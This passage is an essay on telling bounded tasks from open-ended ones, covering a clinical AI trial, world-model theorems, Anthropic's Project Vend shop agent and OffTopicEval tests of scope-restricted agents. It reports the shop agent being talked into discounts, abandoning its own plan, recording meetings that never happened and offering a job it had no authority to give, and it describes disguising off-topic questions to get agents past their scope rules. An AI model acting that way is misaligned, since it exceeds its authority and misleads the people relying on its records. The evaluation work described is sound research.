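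ReachMD reports that in the randomised trial that followed, 52 clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do, worked with the tool and 51 worked without it. The trial covered 9,691 patients. According to epocrates, reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used the tool found that it led to more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 serious alerts safe and appropriate, and no serious harm was linked to the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

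Alastair Denniston, a professor of regulatory science, said in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that AI can fit safely into clinical work. The trial supports this, but it neither shows that patients became healthier nor rules out a modest benefit. If the two groups were about equal in size, the figures are compatible with anything from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 points more. The true range is wider because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

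An average like this can also hide the cases where a second opinion matters most. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer called Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with stopping her from sending the child home. She instead referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If the tool caught one such child in every 2,000 patients, the failure rate would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points, far too little for the trial to detect. The tool could help only because Njeri had listened to the child's heart and noticed the sound.

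### Who checks that the rule applies?

Some medical decisions need much less than this. The Ottawa ankle rules, which Ian Stiell and colleagues published in 1992, tell doctors when to X-ray an injured ankle. If the patient has pain around the ankle bones, the doctor presses on the back edge and tip of the bone on each side. The patient needs an X-ray if either bone is tender there, or if the patient couldn't take four steps just after the injury and still can't in the emergency department. In 2003, Lucas Bachmann and colleagues reviewed studies of these rules and similar ones for the middle of the foot. They concluded that the rules detect almost all fractures and could reduce X-rays by 30% to 40%.

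Fixed questions can also work reasonably well for a wider range of complaints. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* (2023) tested several programs on data from 37 real emergency patients. Ada, a symptom checker that asks structured questions, gave unsafe advice about urgency for 5 patients, compared with 15 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 8 for ChatGPT 4.0. The sample is tiny and those models are old, but the results suggest that a general model isn't necessarily safer.

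The ankle rules work well partly because they apply only under certain conditions. Stiell's original study left out children, pregnant women and people whose injury was more than ten days old. Doctors also shouldn't rely on the rules if the patient is drunk, has a more painful injury elsewhere or has lost feeling in the leg. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes, for example, might walk four steps on a broken ankle without much pain.

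A form can record a patient's age and the date of the injury, but checking for lost feeling takes an examination, and a patient who has lost it gradually may not think to mention it. A program could pass doubtful cases to a doctor only if someone or something first recognised them as doubtful.

The 70-year-old man meets all the stated conditions. He is an adult, he is sober, he can feel his leg, and he hurt his ankle an hour ago. If neither bone is tender and he can take four steps, the rules correctly indicate that he doesn't need an X-ray, but he could then go home without anyone asking why he fell.

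## Long horizons and the need for a world model

Lengthening a task can make it a different kind of task, even if every step stays as simple as before. A triage nurse makes one decision about each patient and moves on, but a shopkeeper's decisions last week limit what the shop can do this week.

Suppose a small shop has £500. It buys cans of drink for £1 and sells them for £2, and customers want 200 cans a week. The shopkeeper spends £400 on novelty metal cubes, which will sell for £500 over the next month. The cubes make a profit of £100, but buying them leaves only £100 for drinks. In the first week the shop therefore sells 100 cans instead of 200 and loses £100 of profit, which cancels the gain. To see this in time, the shopkeeper has to predict next week's sales before buying the cubes.

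Errors also accumulate. If each of 100 steps goes right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. If the shopkeeper notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, this rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%. But to notice a mistake, the shopkeeper usually needs some idea of what should have happened, such as that the cash balance should be £400 rather than £340.

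A shopkeeper planning a month ahead has to revise the plan when deliveries arrive late or customers change their minds. If each of the 30 days could go in just two ways, the month would have 2³⁰ possible histories, over a billion, which is too many to plan for individually. A rule such as "order more when ten are left" covers many of them, but it fails when the supplier closes for a holiday. To handle that, the shopkeeper needs a world model, an internal representation they can use to predict what follows from an action. The model needn't be detailed. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

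### Can an agent do without one?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. On this view, a machine that keeps observing and reacting doesn't need a separate model. A thermostat can control a room's temperature this way for years, and developers have since trained many capable agents without a component for predicting the results of actions.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The environment in the proof has a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with transition probability P. Together, these probabilities describe how the environment responds to each action in each state.

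The agent's goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n is the largest number of successive subgoals that the agent can handle reliably. With a failure rate of δ, the agent's chance of success on every goal of depth up to n must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

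Richens and colleagues showed how to calculate an estimate of each transition probability from the agent's choices alone. For n greater than 1, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound at n = 2 is about 0.75, which is uninformative because no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5. The bound falls to about 0.11 at n = 51 and about 0.03 at n = 501. Depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at n = 501 its choices still determine P to within 0.1.

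### Bets that reveal predictions

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. A researcher tells the robot to press one of two buttons and then push the door ten times. If it presses the red button, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times; if it presses the blue one, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot commits to a bet when it presses a button, so its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

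The researcher repeats this for different values of k. When k is 6, the door will open more than six times with probability 65%, so the best possible agent presses the blue button. When k is 7, the door will open at most seven times with probability 62%, so the same agent presses the red button. The switch at seven openings out of ten suggests that P is about 0.7. A less reliable agent might switch at the wrong value of k, but δ limits the error. With δ = 0.5, it could first choose red only when k is 6, 7 or 8.

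Each push takes two subgoals, one for getting to the door and pushing and one for the outcome. The button adds one more to the total, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21 and 250 pushes make one of depth 501.

Greater depth requires a better model because small misjudgements do more harm. Suppose each push has a 50% chance of opening the door, but the robot acts as if the chance were 55%. On a single push this does no harm, since the two bets are equally good. Over 250 pushes with k = 131, the robot would bet on more than 131 openings and win about 21% of the time, while the opposite bet would win about 79% of the time. An agent with δ = 0.1 can't make that choice.

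Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the researchers had designed these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model that is already there. Only the proof supports the claim that other kinds of agent must have one.

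The proof also shows that an agent has a "model" only in the sense that its choices contain the transition probabilities. It doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan, or that it has learned why they are what they are. The orbit predictor that Vafa and colleagues tested could forecast planets' orbits almost perfectly without having learned Newton's law, and an agent could likewise have accurate probabilities for a sticking door without having learned that damp wood makes it stick.

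A world model can omit rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 times, the error bound at n = 501 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.002, twice the event's probability. An agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the definition. Competence over a long horizon therefore does not guarantee that an agent can handle the kind of rare case that makes triage difficult.

### Immediate goals and incomplete views

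An agent that only has to get the next step right needs much less. Suppose a robot has to go through one of two doors immediately. It should choose the left door whether the left and right doors open 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1% of the time, so an observer can learn almost nothing about either figure from its choice. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent always makes the best choice for immediate outcomes, its choices put no limit on any single transition probability, so it can be perfect at such goals without a world model.

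The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose partly at random, the result holds only if δ is below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons wins at least half as often as the best possible agent, even though its choice carries no information about the door.

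The theorem holds even for an agent that cannot tell any state from any other, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually get to the door as often as it needs to. Its only decision is which bet to make at the start, and for that it must know the odds. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the odds. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. Most real tasks have deadlines, so the extension to partial observation is a weak basis for claims about them.

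The third extension reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at. Cifuentes offers it bets on unbroken runs, such as three openings in a row against ten failures in a row. If the best possible agent prefers the three openings, then P³ is at least (1 − P)¹⁰, so P is at least about 0.30. Enough of these comparisons give a close estimate of P, and the number needed grows only in proportion to n. An agent's choices can therefore contain a model even if the agent isn't very general, which makes the theorem more relevant to systems built for a limited range of work.

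### When conditions change

All these results concern an agent that takes on new goals in an environment that stays the same. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that can keep making good decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, which covers the effects of interventions as well as which things occur together. The better the agent's decisions, the more accurate this model must be.

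Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To judge who is at risk, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The pneumonia models that rated asthma patients as low-risk did not represent these kinds of effects, so they would have failed as soon as doctors acted on their predictions.

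Richens and colleagues later pointed out that coping with changed conditions requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a shop finds that cola and crisps sell together. It can stock both sensibly without knowing whether people come in for cola and add crisps, or the reverse. But if the price of cola doubles, the shop needs to know which in order to decide how many crisps to buy.

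The causal result has a large gap for long tasks. It covers only tasks in which a decision doesn't affect the environment that determines how good the decision was, such as predicting a patient's risk. It doesn't cover running a shop, because a shopkeeper's decisions constantly change the shop. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to such tasks, but they didn't extend it.

### A long horizon in a small world

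None of these theorems shows that a long task requires general knowledge, because the model they imply covers only the agent's own environment. In the 20-state experiment, each of the 100 combinations of state and action had at most five possible outcomes, so the complete world model was a table of no more than 500 probabilities. An agent could keep pursuing goals of depth 501 there without learning anything else. Chess games can also last a hundred moves or more, but Deep Blue had the rules from the start, which determine exactly what each move does.

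A task with a long horizon requires broad knowledge only when many kinds of things can affect the outcome. A vending machine with ten slots, each holding up to ten items, has 11¹⁰ possible combinations of stock levels, or about 26 billion. If customers can only press buttons, the machine's world is still bounded, and a program can track each slot separately. If customers can also write to the machine's manager and ask for anything, what happens next month may depend on fashions, local wages or a joke that spreads around an office.

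The theorems also concern agents that can pursue many different goals on request. A system with one fixed goal, such as a thermostat, may need very little of the model, however long it runs. Elapsed time doesn't add depth, since waiting a year for a single delivery is one subgoal.

Their proof also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other and that the transition probabilities never change. A real shop can go bankrupt, and customers who get a discount once may expect it again. Richens and colleagues think realistic environments would probably require even more of an agent. This is plausible, but they didn't prove it.

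### A shop run by a language model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* put a language model in such an environment. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, consisting of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's partner, the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, had already developed Vending-Bench, a test in which language models run a simulated vending machine business. The two companies wanted to see how the idea worked with real customers.

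The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and to avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. It could search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. People from Andon Labs did the physical work and played the wholesalers without telling the agent.

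Claudius lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others made similar requests. Claudius quoted prices without researching them, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes to sell for less than they cost. It also didn't accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

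The discounts are the clearest example of a long-horizon failure. Customers talked Claudius into many of them, and each one cost little. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius could describe the problem and produce a sensible plan, but its later decisions didn't follow it, so the failure doesn't look like a missing world model. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, and said learning and memory had been substantial challenges.

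Claudius's notes could also be wrong. On 31 March, it referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next day it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The episode ended after Claudius recorded a meeting with security staff that never happened. Anthropic couldn't explain what triggered the episode. A false note might do no harm in a short task, but an agent that runs for months may rely on it long afterwards.

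### What better tools changed

A follow-up that December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports much better results. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was one of the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and it rarely had a week with a loss.

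This suggests that much of the original difficulty was bounded. Comparing a price with a cost is arithmetic, and a checklist can ensure it happens every time. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, and the staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. People still had to approve purchases, deliver goods and rescue the agents from awkward situations. The trial ended with Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may need less help.

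A second agent, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. In one message it gave $12,287.25 as the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000, an error of more than $60.

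The remaining failures involved things that no stock record would contain. When an employee reported thefts, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Another employee proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. The chief executive drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which one side would pay the other if the market price turned out differently.

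The agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans this kind of contract for onions. That law may well have been in the model's training text, but nothing in the request suggested looking for it. Anthropic thinks that simulations such as Vending-Bench are of limited use for predicting how real deployments will go. A simulated shop could test an agent's knowledge of the onion law only if a person, or a program playing a customer, happened to ask for onions.

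## How to tell a bounded task from a disguised open-ended one

Selling is a bounded task for a shop whose customers can only use buttons, but not for one that accepts written requests. Most tasks are harder to classify because the same short description can fit both kinds. Researchers in AI and decision theory drew similar distinctions long before language models existed, and their difficulties are a good guide to how well any test can classify tasks.

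### Well-structured problems and small worlds

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

- There is a definite criterion for a solution and a mechanical way to apply it.
- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
- It can represent every move, including moves it might consider but never make.
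- It can represent anything it might learn about the problem.
- If it acts on the outside world, its picture of what its actions do is completely accurate.
- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

Simon thought that few real problems have all six. An architect's client states only a few requirements for a house. Others occur to the architect along the way, and nobody could list in advance every material or structure worth considering. But at any moment the architect is working on a smaller problem, such as designing a heating system that keeps the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. Simon called designing the house "well structured in the small" and ill structured in the large.

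Each part of a design can be right and the whole still wrong if the architect forgets how the parts affect each other. Simon quoted an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. Some fourteen departments each had a fairly well-defined job, and they settled their conflicts at round-table meetings. The torpedo department's task would have looked bounded on its own, because the open-ended work took place in the meetings.

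On this view, problems become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". A task can therefore look bounded because someone has already done the open-ended part. In the triage studies, doctors had done that part by writing tidy cases.

Simon and Allen Newell had argued that preparation could not be all the work. If it were, only the first task of a given kind would be a problem, since the solver could reuse the same structure for the rest. Their argument suggests that a sign of an open-ended task is that people have to keep changing the structure instead of imposing it once.

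The statistician Leonard Savage made a related distinction in 1954. In his theory of decisions, a consistent person chooses as if she had given every possible state of the world a probability and picked the act with the best average result. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world, which is one where she can work out beforehand how she would interpret anything she might learn. His example of a small world was a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can add the sixth egg to the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two states of the egg and three possible acts, there are only six outcomes to consider.

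A large world is one where people can't anticipate everything that might be relevant, according to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017), which is nearly the same as saying that a task is open-ended. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer who wants to use as little tin as possible for a soup can with one who designs an aircraft's flight controls. The can is a matter of geometry. If it has radius r and must hold a volume V, it needs an area of

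2πr² + 2V/r

which is smallest when the can is exactly as tall as it is wide. Most soup cans are taller than that, presumably because manufacturers also care about shelf space and how a can fits in the hand. The problem is small only for someone who has decided that nothing but tin matters.

These distinctions classify chess differently. Binmore counts a game as a small world "almost by definition", while Savage thought that not even a game of chess could be planned completely in advance. Simon considered a single move well structured and a whole game ill structured. Savage and Simon were considering size as well as openness. A test for hidden generality should depend only on openness, since chess is huge but Deep Blue could handle it by searching.

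### Seven questions

Ideally, a formal proof would settle the matter. Ho, Farid and Majumdar (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Comparing the Complexity of Robotic Tasks*, took a step toward this for robots. They say that one task reduces to another if any successful method for the second becomes a successful method for the first once you translate what the robot sees and does. For example, a robot that can always reach the north side of a symmetrical map can reach the east side if software rotates its map, and then its movements, by a quarter turn. They also define a measure, from 0 to 1, of how complex one task is relative to another.

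But the method requires a set of possible states and a numerical score for success, which an open-ended task lacks. Savage couldn't give a general rule for choosing a small world either, and thought it was a matter of judgement and experience. The questions below are meant to help with that judgement, and each comes with an observation that would help answer it.

1. Can someone list the inputs, or describe them with a grammar (a set of rules that generates every valid input)? Collect a month of real inputs and count those that the rules don't cover.
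2. Does a check of correctness exist that needs no judgement? Have two competent people mark the same finished cases separately, and see how often they disagree.
3. Can facts outside the input change the right answer? Give the same written input to an experienced insider and a skilled outsider, and compare their answers and the time they take.
4. Does anyone gain by misleading the system? Work out what a wrong answer would be worth to the person who supplies the input, and watch whether the inputs change once people learn how the system decides.
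5. Must the system predict what a person believes, wants or will do? Imagine the same input from someone else, and see whether the right answer changes.
6. How far off is the result by which people will judge the answer? For past mistakes, count the days and the further decisions that came before anyone noticed.
7. Who handles the exceptions now? Sit with the people who do the job and write down every time they phone someone, look something up or ignore the rules.

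*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared the time that maintainers and outside contractors spent on the same five real issues from one of METR's own software projects. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution scored only 0.25 out of 1. Overall, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

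The sample is very small, and some of the extra time probably went into reading code that a program could also read. But the result suggests that the maintainers were using a lot of knowledge that the written issues left out, such as the software's earlier bugs.

### Parcels, invoices and expense claims

The table applies the questions to three office tasks that sound equally routine.

| | Sorting parcels by postcode | Extracting totals from invoices | Approving expense claims |
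|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone list or describe the inputs? | Yes: the UK has fewer than two million postcodes, in a few fixed patterns | Mostly: layouts vary, but nearly all have items, tax and a total | No: people can claim for anything and explain it in their own words |
| Is there a check without judgement? | Yes: look up the postcode in the routing table | Mostly: items and tax should add up to the total | No: people disagree about what is reasonable |
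| Can outside facts change the answer? | Rarely, and staff can update the table when a depot closes | Sometimes: a discount agreed by phone | Often: who came to the dinner, and why |
| Does anyone gain by misleading it? | Hardly anyone | Some suppliers and fraudsters | Yes, some claimants |
| Must it predict a person? | No | Rarely | Yes: it must judge the claimant's purpose and honesty |
| How far off is the result? | Hours, at the next depot | Weeks, when a supplier queries the payment | Months, or never without an audit |
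| Who handles exceptions now? | A clerk who reads damaged labels | A clerk who phones the supplier | A manager who knows the claimant |
| Verdict | Bounded | Bounded for most inputs | Open-ended |

Whether routing a parcel is a bounded task depends on what input the program receives. A program given a postcode only has to look it up, but one given a photograph of a smudged label on which the postcode and street don't match has to work out where the sender meant the parcel to go.

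Approving expense claims is an open-ended task even though the answer is only yes or no. A £90 dinner may be a reasonable expense if the guest was a client about to renew a contract, but not if he was the claimant's brother-in-law, and the receipt is the same in both cases. Paying everyone a fixed daily allowance would avoid this judgment, but only by removing the need to approve claims.

Reading the total from an invoice falls between a bounded task and an open-ended one. Most invoices have one total, which simple arithmetic can confirm. Some show £1,200 for the work, a £300 deposit and £900 still to pay, and for these the specification can state which figure the company wants. But no specification will cover everything a supplier might write in the margin.

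Processing invoices can be a task that is bounded for most inputs. Suppose 300 of 10,000 invoices are unusual. The program gets all the ordinary ones right, and a check that the figures add up sends 240 of the unusual ones to a clerk. The other 60 go through with a wrong total, so 99.4% of the invoices are handled correctly, counting those sent to the clerk. Arithmetic can't detect the 60 errors. One might be a credit note laid out like an invoice, on which the figures add up but the supplier owes the company money.

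The middle verdict therefore covers two tasks. Extracting totals from ordinary invoices is bounded, but recognising which invoices aren't ordinary can be as open-ended as anything in the expense claims. The ankle rules involve the same split, since they work well once someone has checked that they apply. The verdict's usefulness depends on how many of the exceptions are obvious.

### Testing by experiment

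People can answer the seven questions only from what they know or think of, so experiments are useful too. In the simplest one, testers change one detail of a case at a time. They start with details that shouldn't matter, such as the font, then change ones that should, such as the words "credit note". If the program changes its answer when an irrelevant detail changes, or keeps it when a relevant one does, it is relying on the wrong cues. ChatGPT Health did this when normal laboratory results stopped it from showing a suicidal patient the helpline message.

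To learn about the task rather than the program, testers can change details that the program never receives and give the cases to experts. For example, if experts change their decision on an expense claim when they learn who the dinner guest was, the claim form leaves out information that the decision depends on.

Such experiments are easy to get wrong. Kwa and colleagues made one of METR's tasks messier. The original task was to find a fact in "the AR report", which was somewhere in a set of folders. In the new version, they gave the files and folders meaningless names and didn't say which report contained the fact. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 model succeeded in 50% of its attempts, up from 34%.

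The original wording misled the model, which often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. The researchers had changed two things at once, and one of them helped. They ran about a hundred attempts, and if half were on each version, a difference of 16 percentage points could also be partly luck.

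A second experiment compares a small specialised model with a general one, scoring common and rare cases separately. For example, on the 10,000 invoices, a specialised model might get 99.5% of the ordinary ones and 40% of the 300 unusual ones right, while a general model gets 99.3% and 85%. Their overall scores would be close, at 97.7% and 98.9%, but the general model would be 45 percentage points ahead on the unusual invoices. A specialised model that kept up on both groups would be good evidence that the task doesn't need much breadth.

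Recent studies have made such comparisons, though they reported averages rather than separate results for common and rare cases. In the 2026 customer-service results, narrow training brought the small Qwen3-8B fairly close to Claude Opus 4.5 on single attempts but left it less dependable over repeated ones. Google's adapted image generator, also tested in 2026, beat a specialist on street scenes that were new to both, but lost to a specialist that had trained on the scenes being tested. This fits the idea that narrow training is best for familiar cases and breadth helps with unfamiliar ones, although two models can differ in many other ways.

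The third experiment is to see whether errors level off as the amount of task data grows. Researchers often describe the error rate after training on n examples as

E(n) = c + a/nᵇ

where a and b describe how fast the model learns and c is the floor, the part of the error that more examples won't remove. Say that the error is 8% after 1,000 invoices and b is ½. With no floor, it falls to 4% after 4,000 invoices, 2% after 16,000 and 1% after 64,000. With a floor of 2%, the figures are 5%, 3.5% and 2.75%. It takes a lot of data to tell these apart with confidence.

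An error floor doesn't prove that a task is open-ended, because the model may be too small or some of the answers used for marking may be wrong. Testers can try a larger model and recheck a sample of the answers. If the floor remains, they can give experts exactly the same input the model receives for the cases it gets wrong. If the experts can't agree on those cases either, the input probably lacks a necessary fact.

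### METR's messiness ratings

METR has also tried to rate something close to open-endedness directly. Two contractors and a researcher labelled its longer software and research tasks for 16 "messiness" factors, which Kwa and colleagues list in full. Several resemble the questions above: no program can fully score the result, opponents will exploit weak play, the environment changes by itself, or the agent must find out something it couldn't have known beforehand. Another is that a solution could meet every stated condition and still be useless. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a small language model that scores well but takes a minute to produce each word or fragment of a word.

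Kwa and colleagues found that AI models succeeded less often on the messier tasks. They then divided the tasks into a messier and a less messy group, and success rates in both rose at a similar pace as newer models came out. Two early models, from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families, solved none of the messier tasks. The researchers concluded that messiness lowers performance but doesn't slow improvement, though they still doubted that progress on such tasks would carry over to realistic work.

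Language models' success on the messier tasks did not stay near zero, which is real evidence against the idea that those tasks need an ability the models lack. But the tasks were only mildly messy. A program scored every one of them, and none involved other autonomous agents, so two of the most important sources of open-endedness hardly varied. Kwa and colleagues also admit that they chose messiness factors they expected to trouble current models, which could make messiness look more harmful than it is.

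Messier tasks also tended to take people longer, so some of the difference may be due to length. Length is also an uneven guide to difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

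How hard a task is for a model clearly depends on more than the task's length. Kwa and colleagues predicted each model's performance on each task from the task's length and the model's overall ability. Different models tended to fall short of these predictions on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.38 (0.71 before the adjustment). Messiness may be part of the reason.

### How good does the answer have to be?

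People who disagree about whether a task is bounded may have different standards in mind. Let q be the share of cases that are open-ended, and suppose that a narrow method gets all the others right and guesses correctly in a share g of the open-ended ones. Its accuracy is

1 − q(1 − g)

If 3% of invoices are unusual and the method guesses a third of them correctly, it is 98% accurate. For a company that needs 95%, the task is bounded. For one that needs 99.99%, the method can make only one mistake in 10,000 invoices, so it has to get 299 of the 300 unusual ones right, and it can't do that by guessing. On this view, calling a task bounded makes sense only if you state the required level of performance. Bar-Hillel made much the same point about translation when he complained of the "80% fallacy".

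The highest standards are also very hard to check. To be 95% confident that a program is at least 95% accurate, testers need 59 random cases without a mistake. To be equally confident that it is at least 99.99% accurate, they need about 30,000. Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring success rates of 95% or more also takes an answer key with almost no errors. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a key for 30,000 cases contains about 30 errors, while a program that is 99.99% accurate makes only about three. For expense claims, 99.99% accuracy may not mean anything. If two sensible managers disagree about 5% of claims, there is no agreed answer to check the program against on those claims.

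METR's best-known measure has the opposite problem, because it reports the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes quite a gap between that length and the length the model completes 80% of the time.

A required level of accuracy also needs a stated mix of cases on which to measure it. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar (2026) defines an agent's competence relative to a distribution of tasks and an allowed failure rate, and argues that claims of general intelligence are undefined without them. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make such a claim false, because performance can drop sharply on some groups of tasks, which the paper calls cliff sets.

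A small change in the mix of invoices can only cause a small change in average accuracy, so this is less alarming than it sounds. If a program is wrong about exactly 1% of invoices and 1% is the limit, one more error per 1,000 invoices breaks the guarantee but lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, which few companies would notice.

A small error rate may not stay small if someone profits from the errors. Suppose a program wrongly approves one type of expense claim, which makes up 1% of all claims, and gets everything else right, so it is 99% accurate. Once employees discover this, that type might grow to 10% of claims, and accuracy would fall to 90% although the program hadn't changed. So a required level of accuracy is enough to make parcel sorting a bounded task, because the mix of postcodes doesn't depend on how well the program sorts them, but it isn't enough for tasks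 where people can gain by misleading the program.

### Where the questions mislead

The seven questions can make a task look more demanding than it is. Pluribus beat professional poker players without studying them, even though poker players gain by misleading each other. Programs that only track the steps of a solution teach algebra about as well as many human tutors, even though tutoring seems to require a model of what each pupil believes. In both cases a person would do the job by thinking about someone else, but the program used another method. The encoding test can also overstate difficulty, since it classes contract review as AI-complete because of clauses that nobody drafts. A worrying answer is a good reason to run the experiments before deciding anything.

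Reassuring answers are less reliable, because they depend on someone having thought of the right possibility. Most of the questions would have had reassuring answers for the data on pneumonia patients, since the inputs were a fixed list of facts about each patient, the outcome was definite and nobody was trying to mislead the model. But the important question was how hospitals had treated the patients with asthma, and someone had to think to ask it.

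Binmore thinks this is unavoidable in a large world. People with limited time sensibly examine the events they consider likely and neglect those that seem barely possible, so when one of those happens, they have to think again. His main example is the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

A judgment that a task is bounded can go out of date when the inputs change, such as when suppliers adopt a new form of invoice or the post office starts accepting parcels from abroad. The clerk who handles the exceptions will probably notice first, because there will be more of them. If the company dismissed the clerk when it automated the task, the change may go unnoticed until the suppliers complain.

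## What hidden generality does to safety claims based on a restricted task

A company that has found a task to be bounded can reasonably expect a system built for it to do little harm. People often expect the same of a system whose task only sounds bounded. Both expectations rest on a task-restricted safety claim, the claim that a system is safe because its developers built it for one limited task or confined it to one. Written out as an argument, the claim has three premises:

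1. The system does only task T.
2. T needs only certain capabilities, C.
3. C cannot cause serious harm.

If all three are true, the system is safe.

Safety claims based on a restricted task were true of Deep Blue. It could only choose chess moves, choosing them took only search and a scoring formula, and chess moves don't hurt anyone.

Now suppose a company tells a general language model to read the totals on invoices and do nothing else. The premises sound just as plausible, but premise 1 is now a prediction about how the model will behave. Deep Blue couldn't do anything but play chess, whereas the language model can also write software or forge an invoice, and only its instructions restrict it to reading totals. If the prediction is wrong, the other two premises put no limit on the harm, because they concern only the abilities needed to read invoices.

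### Instructions to keep to one subject

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models keep to the purpose a developer gives them. They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose agents, including a bank's help desk, a medical appointment scheduler and a human resources assistant. The instructions listed what each agent should handle and must refuse, and included rules for resisting attempts to get around the limits. Each agent then received 50 English questions within its purpose and 3,351 outside it, taken from academic exams.

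In a harder version, a language model rewrote the outside questions so that they looked like part of the agent's job but still asked for the same thing. For example, an algebra problem might reach the personnel assistant as a query about an employee's leave.

| Model | Accepted questions within its purpose | Refused plain outside questions | Refused disguised outside questions |
|---|---|---|---|
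| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

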